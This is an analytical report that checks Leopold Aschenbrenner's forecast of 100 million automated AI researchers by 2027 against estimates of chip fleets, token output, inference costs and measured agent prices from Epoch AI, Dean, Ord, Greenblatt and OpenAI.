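# Does inference compute cap Aschenbrenner's "100 million automated AI researchers"?

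## Where does the figure of 100 million automated researchers come from?

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay on the future of artificial intelligence. Aschenbrenner (2024) called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI models could do the work of an AI researcher. He added that the chips existing by then could run enough of these models to match perhaps 100 million human researchers. A leading AI company at the time had a few hundred people doing such research. The automated researchers would improve AI, the improved AI would do the research faster, and a decade of progress might fit into a year. Writers on AI call this feedback loop an intelligence explosion, a phrase I. J. Good used in 1965.

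Two months after the essay's release, Kannegieter (2024) wrote in *Lawfare* that its case for the imminent arrival of human-level AI rested on assumptions that needed further scrutiny. One objection is that every automated researcher occupies expensive chips for as long as it runs. If each one needs a great many chips, there might be only 1 million or 10,000 researchers instead of 100 million, or they might work very slowly, and the intelligence explosion might not happen. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* makes the related complaint that most research on explosive economic growth leaves out the economics of running an AI lab.

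### Tokens, chips and copies

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. In training, a developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Inference means running the finished model, which produces one token at a time while its parameters stay fixed. Each token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, as the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt explains in *How fast can we perform a forward pass*, so a larger model needs more computation to run. AI companies also need computing power for experiments, because researchers have to test their ideas for better training methods, usually on small models first.

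Training, inference and experiments compete for the same stock of chips. Forecasters usually express a stock of different chips as an equivalent number of Nvidia A100s or of their successor, the H100. One H100 has roughly the peak speed of three A100s.

A copy is one running instance of a model. Copies can run fast or slowly depending on the hardware, so the number of copies is a poor measure of how much work gets done. Aschenbrenner therefore counts human-equivalents. One human-equivalent is the amount of AI output that he treats as one person's work. Ten copies at human speed make ten human-equivalents, and so does one copy at ten times human speed. The conversion requires choosing a number of tokens per hour to represent one human.

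### The calculation

The whole calculation fits in a footnote to the essay's second chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*. Its steps are these:

1. By 2027 there will be tens of millions of A100-equivalents.
2. An A100-equivalent costs about $1 an hour.
3. OpenAI charges about $0.03 per 1,000 tokens for GPT-4 Turbo, a faster version of its model GPT-4, so a dollar buys about 33,000 tokens.
4. The fleet can therefore produce about one trillion tokens an hour.
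5. A human thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour.
6. One trillion divided by 6,000 is about 200 million human-equivalents, working day and night.
7. Setting aside half the chips for experiments leaves 100 million.

The arithmetic holds, with generous rounding. One trillion tokens an hour takes 30 million A100-equivalents, and the unrounded results are 167 million human-equivalents for the whole fleet and 83 million for half of it. But "tens of millions" is a loose phrase, and after the halving a fleet of 10 million would give 28 million human-equivalents, while a fleet of 90 million would give 250 million. The same inputs imply that one A100 produces about nine tokens a second, equivalent to the thinking of five or six people, at 18 cents per person per hour. These last figures are not in the footnote, but the total depends on a researcher costing that little.

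### What the calculation assumes

Aschenbrenner extrapolated the size of the fleet. He expected the clusters that train leading models to grow about a thousandfold (three orders of magnitude, or "OOMs" in his shorthand), to 10 million or more A100-equivalents, and inference fleets to be "much larger still". A news report that Willison (2024) quoted that July put the cluster OpenAI rented from Microsoft at 350,000 A100-equivalents, of which about 290,000 ran ChatGPT. The footnote's forecast of 30 million, which later chip counts can test, is about 86 times the size of that cluster.

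The figure of 100 tokens a minute for human thought is less certain. Aschenbrenner calls it a rough order-of-magnitude estimate and suggests that readers consider their own internal monologue. A year earlier, Steinhardt (2023), in *What will GPT 2030 look like*, put human thought at 380 words a minute, or about 500 tokens. At that rate, the 100 million researchers would become 20 million.

Both numbers describe how fast people think, not how many tokens a model needs to do a given piece of research. This matters because developers have learned to get better answers by letting a model write out long reasoning before it replies, a practice known as inference scaling. Aschenbrenner foresaw that future models would use more tokens, but held that the calculation already covered this because it counted a human-equivalent as 100 tokens a minute. It covers this only if a model can do an hour of a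 researcher's work in 6,000 tokens. If the model needs 60,000, the number of researchers falls by a factor of ten.

He also uses the price OpenAI charges its customers to estimate how many tokens a chip can produce. The footnote's estimate is too low if OpenAI charges more than it pays to rent its chips, and too high if it sells below cost. The price is for a model already on sale in 2024, while the researchers of 2027 would run on a far more capable one. The calculation therefore also assumes that a token from the best available model costs about the same in 2027 as in 2024.

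He gives two arguments for this. The first is based on past prices. GPT-4 cost less to use in mid-2024 than its weaker predecessor GPT-3 had at release, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro outperformed the original GPT-4 at roughly a tenth of the price. The second is based on the Chinchilla scaling laws, according to which the best way to use more training compute is to increase the number of parameters and the amount of training text in equal proportion. Training compute is proportional to the product of the two, so the number of parameters, and with it the cost per token, grows only with the square root of training compute.

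Aschenbrenner expected "effective compute", the product of physical computing power and better algorithms, to grow about 100,000-fold in the four years to the end of 2027. The square root of that is about 316, so each token would naively take 316 times as much compute. But he attributed roughly half of the growth, counted in orders of magnitude, to better algorithms, which is also a factor of about 316. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed to run models by as much as they reduce the compute needed to train them, the two factors cancel and the compute per token stays the same.

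The figure depends heavily on that condition. On the Chinchilla rule, a developer with 316 times the physical compute trains a model about 18 times larger, and better algorithms do not obviously make it smaller. Each token would then take about 18 times as much compute, and 100 million human-equivalents would shrink to fewer than 6 million. This calculation uses Aschenbrenner's inputs, but he does not make it himself. Savings specific to inference would have to close the gap. He concedes that training gains do not always carry over to inference, but replies that many inference savings have nothing to do with training. The fall in prices up to 2024 is reasonable evidence for his view, and better evidence than the scaling argument.

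### An earlier estimate

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had already made a similar estimate without assuming a flat cost per token. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy* (2023), he said that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 at once. He calculated how many copies the chips that trained the model could run afterwards. He put GPT-4's training at about 3 × 10²⁵ operations over roughly four months, or 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. From the Chinchilla rule he inferred a model of about half a trillion parameters, which needs up to 10¹² operations per token. Dividing the operations per second by the operations per token gives 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies writing 10 tokens a second each.

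Davidson then imagined two successors, each with ten times the parameters and ten times the training data of the model before it. At each step, training compute rises a hundredfold and the compute needed per token rises tenfold, so the number of copies rises tenfold, to 3 million and then 30 million.

Each copy of GPT-4 generates ten tokens a second, six times the rate Aschenbrenner counts as one human, so the 300,000 copies amount to 1.8 million human-equivalents. Applying Davidson's method to the thousandfold larger training cluster that Aschenbrenner expected by 2027 gives about 9.5 million copies, or 57 million human-equivalents, before counting any chips outside that cluster. This is the same order of magnitude as Aschenbrenner's 100 million, which he reached by a rather different method, but both figures assume the same chip forecast and the same token rate for a human.

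Steinhardt's own forecast was lower. *What will GPT 2030 look like* forecasts about 1.5 million copies at human speed in 2030, which is about 7.5 million human-equivalents at 100 tokens a minute. He thought his forecast differed from Davidson's mainly because he expected developers to run short of natural text to train on. With less data per parameter, a training cluster is smaller relative to the model it has to run.

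### Trading copies for speed

Some research cannot be split among many workers, because each step depends on the result of the last. A few very fast researchers are more useful there than many slow ones, and Aschenbrenner claims that the same chips could run either. He uses Steinhardt's conversion, in which k³ copies can be replaced by a single copy that runs k² times as fast.

*How fast can we perform a forward pass* derives a tradeoff between how quickly a model produces tokens and the total output of a fleet of chips. Producing a token consists mainly of a long series of multiplications by large matrices of parameters. An operator can cut each matrix into square blocks, put each block on a different chip, and have every chip process a batch of requests from many copies together. If the operator makes the sides of the blocks k times shorter and the batches k times smaller, each chip has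 k³ times less arithmetic to do per step. But each chip also spends more of its time waiting for data and runs at only 1/k of its capacity, so the step finishes k² times sooner and the fleet's total output falls by a factor of k.

The rule breaks down when memory and network delays, one or two microseconds per multiplication, begin to dominate. The speeds Aschenbrenner has in mind are far below that point. Steinhardt estimates that a cluster of A100s could produce a token from a model like Chinchilla in about 0.7 milliseconds. If humans think at 100 tokens a minute, running at 100 times human speed requires only one token every 6 milliseconds. A later paper, *Inference economics of language models* (2025), accounts for these delays and computes the best available combinations of speed and cost per token for popular models. Steinhardt's rule is best read as a first approximation to those combinations.

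Aschenbrenner applies the rule with k = 5. He supposes that the copies start at about 5 times human speed, roughly that of GPT-4 at its release, and concludes that the fleet could instead run about 1 million copies at about 100 times human speed. This does not follow from his total of 100 million human-equivalents, which is 20 million copies at 5 times human speed. Dividing by 5³ leaves 160,000 copies, each at 125 times human speed, which together make 20 million human-equivalents. One million copies at 100 times human speed would still make 100 million, with no loss of total output from the speedup. He may have started from 100 million copies already running at 5 times human speed, since dividing those by 125 gives 800,000, close to his figure. But those copies would make 500 million human-equivalents, five times what the footnote supports.

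The essay goes further and predicts 100 million researchers "each working at 100x human speed" soon after the automation of AI research begins, or 10 billion human-equivalents. Running them on the same chips would take a hundredfold gain in tokens per chip if the extra speed didn't reduce throughput, and nearly 450-fold if the operator had to trade throughput for speed at Steinhardt's rate. Aschenbrenner expects the automated researchers' first achievement to be a 10-fold or 100-fold speedup. He points to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model released a year after the original GPT-4 that was about ten times as fast and performed similarly on tests of reasoning. The example is weaker than it looks because Flash matched a year-old model, while the automated researchers would have to run on the best model available.

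### The bottlenecks he lists

Aschenbrenner discusses several things that might slow an intelligence explosion: a shortage of compute for experiments, parts of the research job that are hard to automate, hard limits on the efficiency of algorithms, and new ideas becoming harder to find. He considers experiment compute the most important of these, though he believes automated researchers could use it at least ten times as effectively as people do. He does not list inference compute as an obstacle, and even treats the inference chips as extra compute that the automated researchers might learn to use for training.

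Aschenbrenner writes of the 100 million figure that "the exact numbers don't matter that much, beyond a simple plausibility demonstration". This is partly justified. He needs only a tenfold acceleration of progress from what he estimates is a millionfold increase in research effort. If his count were a hundred times too high, there would still be the equivalent of 1 million human researchers, compared with the few hundred people at a leading lab.

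## How many researchers could the available chips run?

Generating Aschenbrenner's trillion tokens an hour would take about 30 million A100-equivalents, or 10 million H100-equivalents. Situational Awareness leaves it unclear whether these chips belong to one company or to the whole world. But he compares the automated researchers with the staff of a single leading lab, so it is fairer, and stricter, to test his claim against one company's chips.

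### The predicted fleet and the real one

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that about 16 million were operating worldwide. In Aschenbrenner's units, that is roughly 5 million A100-equivalents for OpenAI, a sixth of what his calculation needs, and 48 million for the world. The world figure is less certain because it assumes that chips enter service three months after they are sold. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and if the delay is six months, only 12 million of them were operating.

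The estimate for OpenAI is based on the company's disclosures that its data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI divides the power added each year among the chips Nvidia was selling at the time, using the power draw of a standard server for each chip (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). A separate estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025, comes to 1.64 million. Both methods probably miss the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which might increase the total by up to a quarter.

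In September 2026 Epoch AI refined the figure to 1.74 million, with a 90% interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. The same update, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimates 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic. The five biggest developers, which are these three and the AI labs of Meta and SpaceX, had about 6 million H100-equivalents in total, or 18 million A100-equivalents.

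OpenAI's fleet has grown about fourfold a year, from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. At that rate, it would reach 7 million at the end of 2026 and pass 10 million, Aschenbrenner's number, in the spring of 2027. A more cautious projection starts from OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of the year, and the new chips are no more efficient than the old ones, OpenAI would then have 11 million H100-equivalents, or 33 million A100-equivalents.

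Spending in 2026 is consistent with this. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter (Josh You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). The company has also committed to between $542 billion and $567 billion of future compute and infrastructure (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

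Growth this fast has a limit, because the leading labs' computing power has been growing faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's more than quadrupled. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, two leading companies together start with a fifth of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year, while the world's stock triples. They hold two fifths after two and a half years and about four fifths after five. From then on, they can grow only as fast as chip production does. To keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks that is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the whole economy.

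That warning mostly concerns the years after 2027. If both growth rates held, OpenAI would have 28 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, less than a fifth of the roughly 144 million worldwide. Investment could still falter before then. But Aschenbrenner's forecast of the chip fleet looks about right on the evidence so far, and a shortage of chips is a weak basis for objecting to his figure of 100 million researchers.

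### Epoch AI's count of digital workers

OpenAI's token output is even closer to Aschenbrenner's forecast than its chip stock is. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy, starting with two estimates of the company's daily token output.

The first way starts from the hardware. OpenAI then had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used about 480,000 of them to run models. Epoch AI assumed that chips reach 5% to 30% of their peak speed in inference, so these chips could do about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5, the company's main model at the time, probably used 50 billion to 300 billion parameters for each token, which takes 100 billion to 600 billion operations. That works out to between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day.

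The second method starts from usage. ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that makes 16 trillion tokens. Adding a quarter for customers who connect their own software to the model brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two methods and got a median estimate of 19 trillion. Google's models were reportedly handling about 35 trillion a day, so the order of magnitude is plausible.

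Nineteen trillion tokens a day is about 0.8 trillion an hour, not far short of the trillion that Aschenbrenner expected in 2027. OpenAI produced them on the equivalent of 1.4 million A100s, whereas the assumptions in his footnote imply 24 million. Each chip produced about 16 times as many tokens as he assumed. He evidently underestimated chip output because he inferred it from the price of GPT-4 Turbo. A more capable model that needs more compute per token might use up some or all of this gain.

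Epoch AI also used two methods to convert tokens into workers. One assumes that people think at 380 words a minute, the rate Steinhardt used, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. By this measure, OpenAI's output equals that of 80 million workers. This method treats a GPT-5 token as worth the same as a token of human thought.

The other method avoids that assumption by counting the tokens GPT-5 uses to complete a task. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to models. On a task that takes a person an hour, such as debugging a program, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. Eight hours of such work therefore takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day is enough for 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

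Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. That interval spans a factor of 750, and Epoch AI called the calculation speculative. It kept both methods because the ratio of machine tokens to human tokens for the same work varies so much from task to task. For example, GPT-5 translates a text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest, but uses far more on METR's tasks.

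These 7 million workers do only the tasks that AI could already do in 2025. OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees with them, let alone 7 million AI researchers, and the count doesn't predict when it could. It estimates how much labor the hardware would support if the models were good enough. Even so, 7 million is far more than the combined staff of the leading AI labs, which Epoch AI put at around 10,000, including non-researchers.

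Comparing chips with brains gives a much lower count. If a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the 10²⁵ operations a day that OpenAI had available for running models would support only about 100,000 workers. By this measure, one second of human thought equals between 1,700 and 10,000 GPT-5 tokens. There is little reason to use this comparison, because estimates of the brain's speed are very uncertain and a model does not have to perform as many operations as a brain to do the same work. The METR figures are better evidence because they are based on finished tasks, though the tasks are all in software and shorter than most research projects.

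### Many copies or fast ones

Dean (2025) approached the question from the hardware side in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI research is automated during that year. The forecast's predictions about chips have held up well. Dean expected 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's later figures are 16 million in operation and 20 million sold. He expected the leading company to have 7 million in early 2027, and OpenAI's fourfold growth would bring it to that number.

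Dean assumed that this company would spend only 6% of its compute on running automated researchers, because more researchers would not have enough compute for their experiments. That share would be 400,000 H100-equivalents in early 2027. He thought it could run 300,000 copies of a very large model at 230 tokens a second each, which he called about 20 times human thinking speed. On that basis, the copies would do the work of 6 million people.

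The number of copies of the model that the chips can run depends more on memory than on arithmetic. To produce each token, a chip reads from its memory the model's parameters and the copy's cache, which is a record of everything that copy has read and written so far. Copies on the same chip can share one reading of the parameters, but each needs its own cache. Memory capacity therefore limits how many copies fit on a chip, and memory bandwidth, the amount of data the memory can deliver per second, limits how fast they run.

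Dean considered 1,000 units of a specialized inference chip that he expected the leading company to design for itself by 2027. Each chip has 17.8 terabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 720 terabytes a second. The model has 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 terabytes when stored as 4-bit numbers. He left 11 terabytes for caches and the rest for other purposes. A copy working with 20,000 tokens of text needs a 25-gigabyte cache, so 440 copies fit on one chip and 440,000 on all of them. To generate one token for every copy it runs, a chip must read the model and all the caches, a total of 16 terabytes. It can do this 45 times a second (720 divided by 16), so each copy generates 45 tokens a second.

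To make each copy faster, the operator can spread the model over ten chips and run only ten copies on each group. Together the ten chips read 7,200 terabytes a second. They hold 5.3 terabytes, made up of a single set of parameters and very little cache, so each copy gets about 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy is now thirty times faster, but the 1,000 chips run only 1,000 copies, which cuts the number of copies by a factor of 440 and total output by a factor of about 15.

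Most of that loss comes at the extreme. Dean's choice lies between the two, and the same formulas reproduce it if each group of four chips runs 300 copies. Each copy then runs five times as fast as it would if the chips ran as many copies as possible, and total output falls by only 13%. Under Steinhardt's rule, a fivefold speedup would cut output by more than half. Dean's figures may understate the loss, however, because they leave out most of the delay in passing data between chips. Either way, Aschenbrenner was right that an operator can trade copies for speed, and a moderate speedup may reduce output by less than he allowed for.

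Longer contexts and limits on arithmetic could each lower the count considerably. A researcher several days into a project may need much more than 20,000 tokens of context. With 200,000, the cache would be ten times as large, and 44 copies would fit on a chip instead of 440. Dean also set aside the limit on how fast the chips can do arithmetic. If the model used all 10 trillion parameters for every token, his 300,000 copies would need almost 90% of the chips' peak speed at 4-bit precision, while Epoch AI considered 5% to 30% realistic. The forecast works only for a model that activates a fraction of its parameters for each token. Dean allowed for this kind of model, and one that used a quarter of its parameters would need about 22% of peak speed.

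Dean forecast that the company would be running 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second by the end of 2027. This part of the forecast assumes an intelligence explosion, so it isn't independent evidence for one. The extra copies are possible partly because the automated researchers make discoveries that shrink the model from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion.

### The counts on one yardstick

These estimates run from 6 million to 100 million, but they use very different definitions of a person. The table converts them all to Aschenbrenner's rate of 6,000 tokens an hour per person. The conversions are new calculations from the sources' published inputs. The third column gives the tokens an hour per person that each estimate implies, averaged over a 24-hour day.

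| Estimate | Total tokens per hour | Tokens per hour counted as one person | Human-equivalents on that yardstick | Human-equivalents at 6,000 tokens per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: OpenAI in 2025 | 790 billion | 110,000 | 7 million | 130 million |
| Dean: 6% of a leading lab's compute, early 2027 | 250 billion | 41,000 | 6 million | 41 million |
| Dean: the same share, late 2027 | 930 billion | 41,000 | 22 million | 155 million |
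| Situational Awareness: half of the 2027 fleet | 500 billion | 6,000 | 83 million, rounded up to 100 million | 83 million |

By Aschenbrenner's measure, OpenAI was running about 130 million human-equivalents in 2025, two years ahead of schedule and on a fraction of the chips. The hardware side of his prediction had in effect come true, although GPT-5 could not do a researcher's job and OpenAI was using the chips to serve customers.

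The totals in the second column differ by less than a factor of four, although Dean counts only 6% of a company's compute and Aschenbrenner counts half. The tokens per researcher in the third column differ by a factor of almost 19, so most of the disagreement is about how many tokens a researcher needs rather than about chips. The true gap is wider, because Epoch AI assumes an eight-hour workday while Aschenbrenner assumes researchers work around the clock. Per hour of work, Epoch AI allows nearly 60 times as many tokens.

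GPT-5 used 17 to 170 times Aschenbrenner's 6,000 tokens to do an hour's work on METR's tasks. At those rates, the half of the 2027 fleet that he set aside for automated researchers would support 500,000 to 5 million of them, working day and night.

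## Would each automated researcher cost too much to run?

The range of 500,000 to 5 million researchers is based on the tokens GPT-5 needs for an hour of software work, and an hour of expert research may need many more. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers the longer it reasons, and then demonstrated o3, which could use 10,000 times as much compute as the smallest version of o1. If AI companies reach expert level mainly by letting models reason longer, each automated expert will need far more chips than Aschenbrenner allowed for.

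### Thinking longer

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that a developer could run millions of copies of a model on the chips that trained it. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) argued that if the model needs 100 times as much inference compute per task, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks, which reduces the number of copies from millions to tens of thousands. Ord thought that the first human-level systems might, for a time, cost more than the people they could replace. Their owner could not then use large profits from running them to buy chips for more copies.

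Longer thinking is also an expensive substitute for a bigger model. By Ord's rule of thumb, ten times as much inference compute is worth about five times as much training compute. To match a model trained with 100 times the compute, a company would have to spend about 720 times as much on each task. Under the Chinchilla rule, running the bigger model would cost only ten times as much per token. A company still has reason to choose longer thinking if it can't train the bigger model or would gain little from it. When Ord wrote, employees of the leading labs were reporting disappointing results from larger training runs.

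Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, made a similar case in *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*. At its highest setting, o3 cost about $3,000 per puzzle on ARC-AGI, a visual reasoning test. It scored 88%, compared with 75% for the average online worker. Kidd expected new models to cost about 1,000 times more to deploy than people had assumed. That would shrink what he calls the deployment overhang, the surplus of copies a company can run as soon as it finishes training a model. The analyst Holden Karnofsky had earlier estimated this surplus at several hundred million copies running for a year, which a thousandfold increase in cost would reduce to several hundred thousand.

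The writer Gwern Branwen replied to Kidd that a lab would not have to keep paying this price. It could have the expensive model solve hard problems, cut the dead ends out of its reasoning, and train a new model on the clean solutions. The new model would then reach similar answers with much less searching, so the thousandfold premium would fall to a hundredfold, then tenfold, then nothing. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, by training a network to predict the results of its own search. But a game of Go has a clear winner, and other commenters doubted that the method would work where answers are hard to check. In AI research, a lab can measure whether a new training method lowers a small model's error, but it may need months to find out whether a line of research was worth pursuing.

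A company can also save long thinking for the problems that need it. If one task in a hundred takes 1,000 times the normal compute and the rest take the normal amount, the average task costs only about 11 times as much as a normal one.

### Capabilities per token

One extra term adds longer thinking to Aschenbrenner's calculation. Capabilities per token is the number of tokens a person would use for a piece of work, at 100 a minute, divided by the number the model uses:

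human-equivalents = (tokens per hour ÷ 6,000) × capabilities per token

A value of 1 leaves his estimate at 100 million automated researchers. The estimate falls to 10 million at 0.1, 1 million at 0.01 and 100,000 at 0.001. At 0.0001, it is still 10,000, about the combined staff of the leading AI labs.

Aschenbrenner claims that 100 tokens a minute already covers longer thinking, which amounts to setting the term at 1. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5's value was between 0.006 and 0.06, so his value was 17 to 170 times too high for that model. OpenAI's chips produced about 16 times as many tokens as he assumed, which partly offsets that error. With both corrections, the half of his 2027 fleet reserved for researchers could run 8 million to 80 million human-equivalents at GPT-5's level. GPT-5 could not do a researcher's job, though, and a model that can may need more tokens, more compute per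 token, or both.

### Greenblatt's 20,000

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, reached a much lower number by counting dollars. In *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, he supposed that the first AI to match top human experts would arrive in about three years, around 2027, and would cost ten times as much as the experts. His calculation runs as follows:

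1. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute in 2024, or $570,000 an hour.
2. If spending triples every year, it reaches about $15 million an hour in 2027.
3. A human expert costs $300 an hour, so an AI doing the same work costs $3,000.
4. The budget therefore pays for 5,000 expert-level AIs at any moment.
5. An AI works about four hours for every hour a person works, because it needs no nights or weekends off, so the 5,000 do the work of 20,000 people.

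OpenAI's spending has followed this trend, which implies $5.1 million an hour in 2026. The $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend that year works out to $5.7 million an hour.

Aschenbrenner's budget is the same as Greenblatt's, $15 million an hour, because he sets aside 15 million A100-equivalents for automated researchers at $1 an hour each. The two forecasts differ only in the assumed cost of an hour of a researcher's work, which is 18 cents for Aschenbrenner and $3,000 for Greenblatt, almost 17,000 times as much. Neither man measured this cost. Aschenbrenner derived his figure from a guess about human thought, and Greenblatt offered the tenfold premium as a supposition in what he called a low-effort estimate.

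Greenblatt did not expect the scarcity to last. GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI trained about a year and a half after GPT-4, was perhaps as capable overall and roughly 100 times cheaper, a gain of about 20-fold a year. He admitted he had picked a striking example, but thought faster AI research would more than make up for this. On a constant budget, 20,000 human-equivalents would become 1 million in about 16 months at 20-fold a year, or in a year at 50-fold. At the slower rate, his price would fall to Aschenbrenner's in a little over three years.

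When a commenter asked how long the scarce phase would last, Greenblatt answered that three months or less seemed plausible. He did not say what would mark its end. If it ends at 1 million human-equivalents, costs would have to fall 50-fold in three months, far faster than any rate in his own estimate. That could happen only if AI had already sped up AI research enormously, so his three-month answer depends on much of the acceleration that a shortage of researchers is supposed to prevent.

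### The price of an hour's work

In December 2025, Ord returned to the subject with actual prices in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He used a METR chart showing how long a task various AI agents could complete at different levels of spending. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Ord divided the cost of a task of that length by the number of human hours it represents, then looked for the point at which each agent's hourly cost was lowest.

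At that point, an hour's worth of human work cost between 40 cents, with Grok 4 or Claude Sonnet 3.5, and $40, with o3, compared with $120 an hour for a human software engineer. Longer tasks cost much more per hour of human work: GPT-5 went from about $13 on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

The next table shows how many researchers working day and night the $15 million an hour that Aschenbrenner and Greenblatt both assume would pay for at these prices. The counts are this report's own calculations.

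| Basis | Cost of an hour of human work | Human-equivalents for $15 million an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | $0.18 | 83 million |
| Ord: Grok 4 at its cheapest | $0.40 | 38 million |
| Ord: GPT-5, 45-minute tasks | $13 | 1.2 million |
| Ord: GPT-5, two-hour tasks | $120 | 125,000 |
| Ord: o3, 90-minute tasks | $350 | 43,000 |
| Greenblatt | $3,000 | 5,000 |

All the measured prices are above Aschenbrenner's and below Greenblatt's, but they are uncertain. METR only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models, and Ord suspected the true prices were several times lower. Customers' prices may also include a profit margin that a company running its own models doesn't pay. But an agent fails half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon, so the cost per success is higher than the prices in the table.

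Analysis of METR's data shows that the ratio of AI cost to human cost at the time horizon has not risen across successive frontier models. This contradicts Ord, who had earlier seen moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially as agents took on longer tasks. If they were, agents would be able to do a researcher's work well before anyone could afford to use them for it. Time horizons still double about every three months when spending per task is capped at 1/32 of what a person would cost. At the human wage Ord uses, that cap is less than $4 an hour, which would put the number of automated researchers at about 4 million.

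Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a response to Ord's wider argument about inference costs, grants that harder tasks often take more steps and that a company pays for those steps every time it runs the model. But the cost of any given capability falls quickly, even when frontier prices are high. Kidd estimated that inference costs fall about tenfold a year, which would eliminate his thousandfold premium in three years. The first automated researchers will by definition be at the frontier, so they will probably be expensive initially, and their number a year or two later depends on how quickly the price drops.

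### When cheaper tokens don't help

Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, takes the cost objection further, arguing that price cuts can barely increase the length of the tasks for which agents are worth their cost. Her model uses Ord's idea that an agent's reliability has a half-life, so an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks will succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The number of attempts the agent needs per success doubles with every extra hour, while a person's cost rises only in proportion to the length of the task.

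In a simple version of this model, an agent with half-life *h* that costs *c* per hour of work breaks even with a human paid *w* per hour on tasks of length *h* × log₂(*w*/*c*). An agent at a tenth of the human wage is worth using on tasks up to 3.3 half-lives long. Doubling that length takes either another tenfold cut in the agent's cost or a doubling of its half-life, so for a research project that takes weeks, reliability matters much more than the price of tokens.

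The model is too pessimistic about work that an agent can divide into parts. It assumes that a failed attempt is worthless and the agent has to start over, whereas a researcher can test each step before moving on. The half-life also isn't fixed, since the time horizons METR measures have been growing exponentially for years. Stakenborg's argument is a reason to expect reliable automated researchers later, but it is weaker evidence about how many a company could afford once it had them.

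### What OpenAI's research agents cost

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) valued the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents in mid-August at more than $600 a day at list prices. For the top tenth of users, it was more than $7,000. The median had reached $2,400 by October, according to The Rundown AI's account of a November follow-up, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That increase is consistent with Emberson's finding in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the biggest spenders reach $23,000 a day.

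The rise reflects heavier use. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* shows that median token output among research staff grew 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026. By October, agents were running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day.

Over an eight-hour day, $2,400 comes to $300 an hour, the rate Greenblatt assumed for a human expert. People choose the agents' tasks, correct their mistakes and decide what to do with the results, so $300 an hour is not the price of an automated researcher. In October, without anyone stepping in, the agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed over this period, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

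The agents' abilities are also uneven. Udinmwen reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running models. In the September figures, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

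A survey of 101 people in the November report allows a rough estimate of what the agents are worth. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team to have frontier agents for three months. If six people with agents do as much as ten without, each person's agents add two thirds of a colleague's output. Those agents cost $2,400 a day, so adding a whole colleague's output would cost $3,600 a day, and $15 million an hour would pay for the output of 100,000 colleagues. The answers were hypothetical, and the extra output depends on having people to direct the agents, so $3,600 a day is at best a price for research assistance in late 2026.

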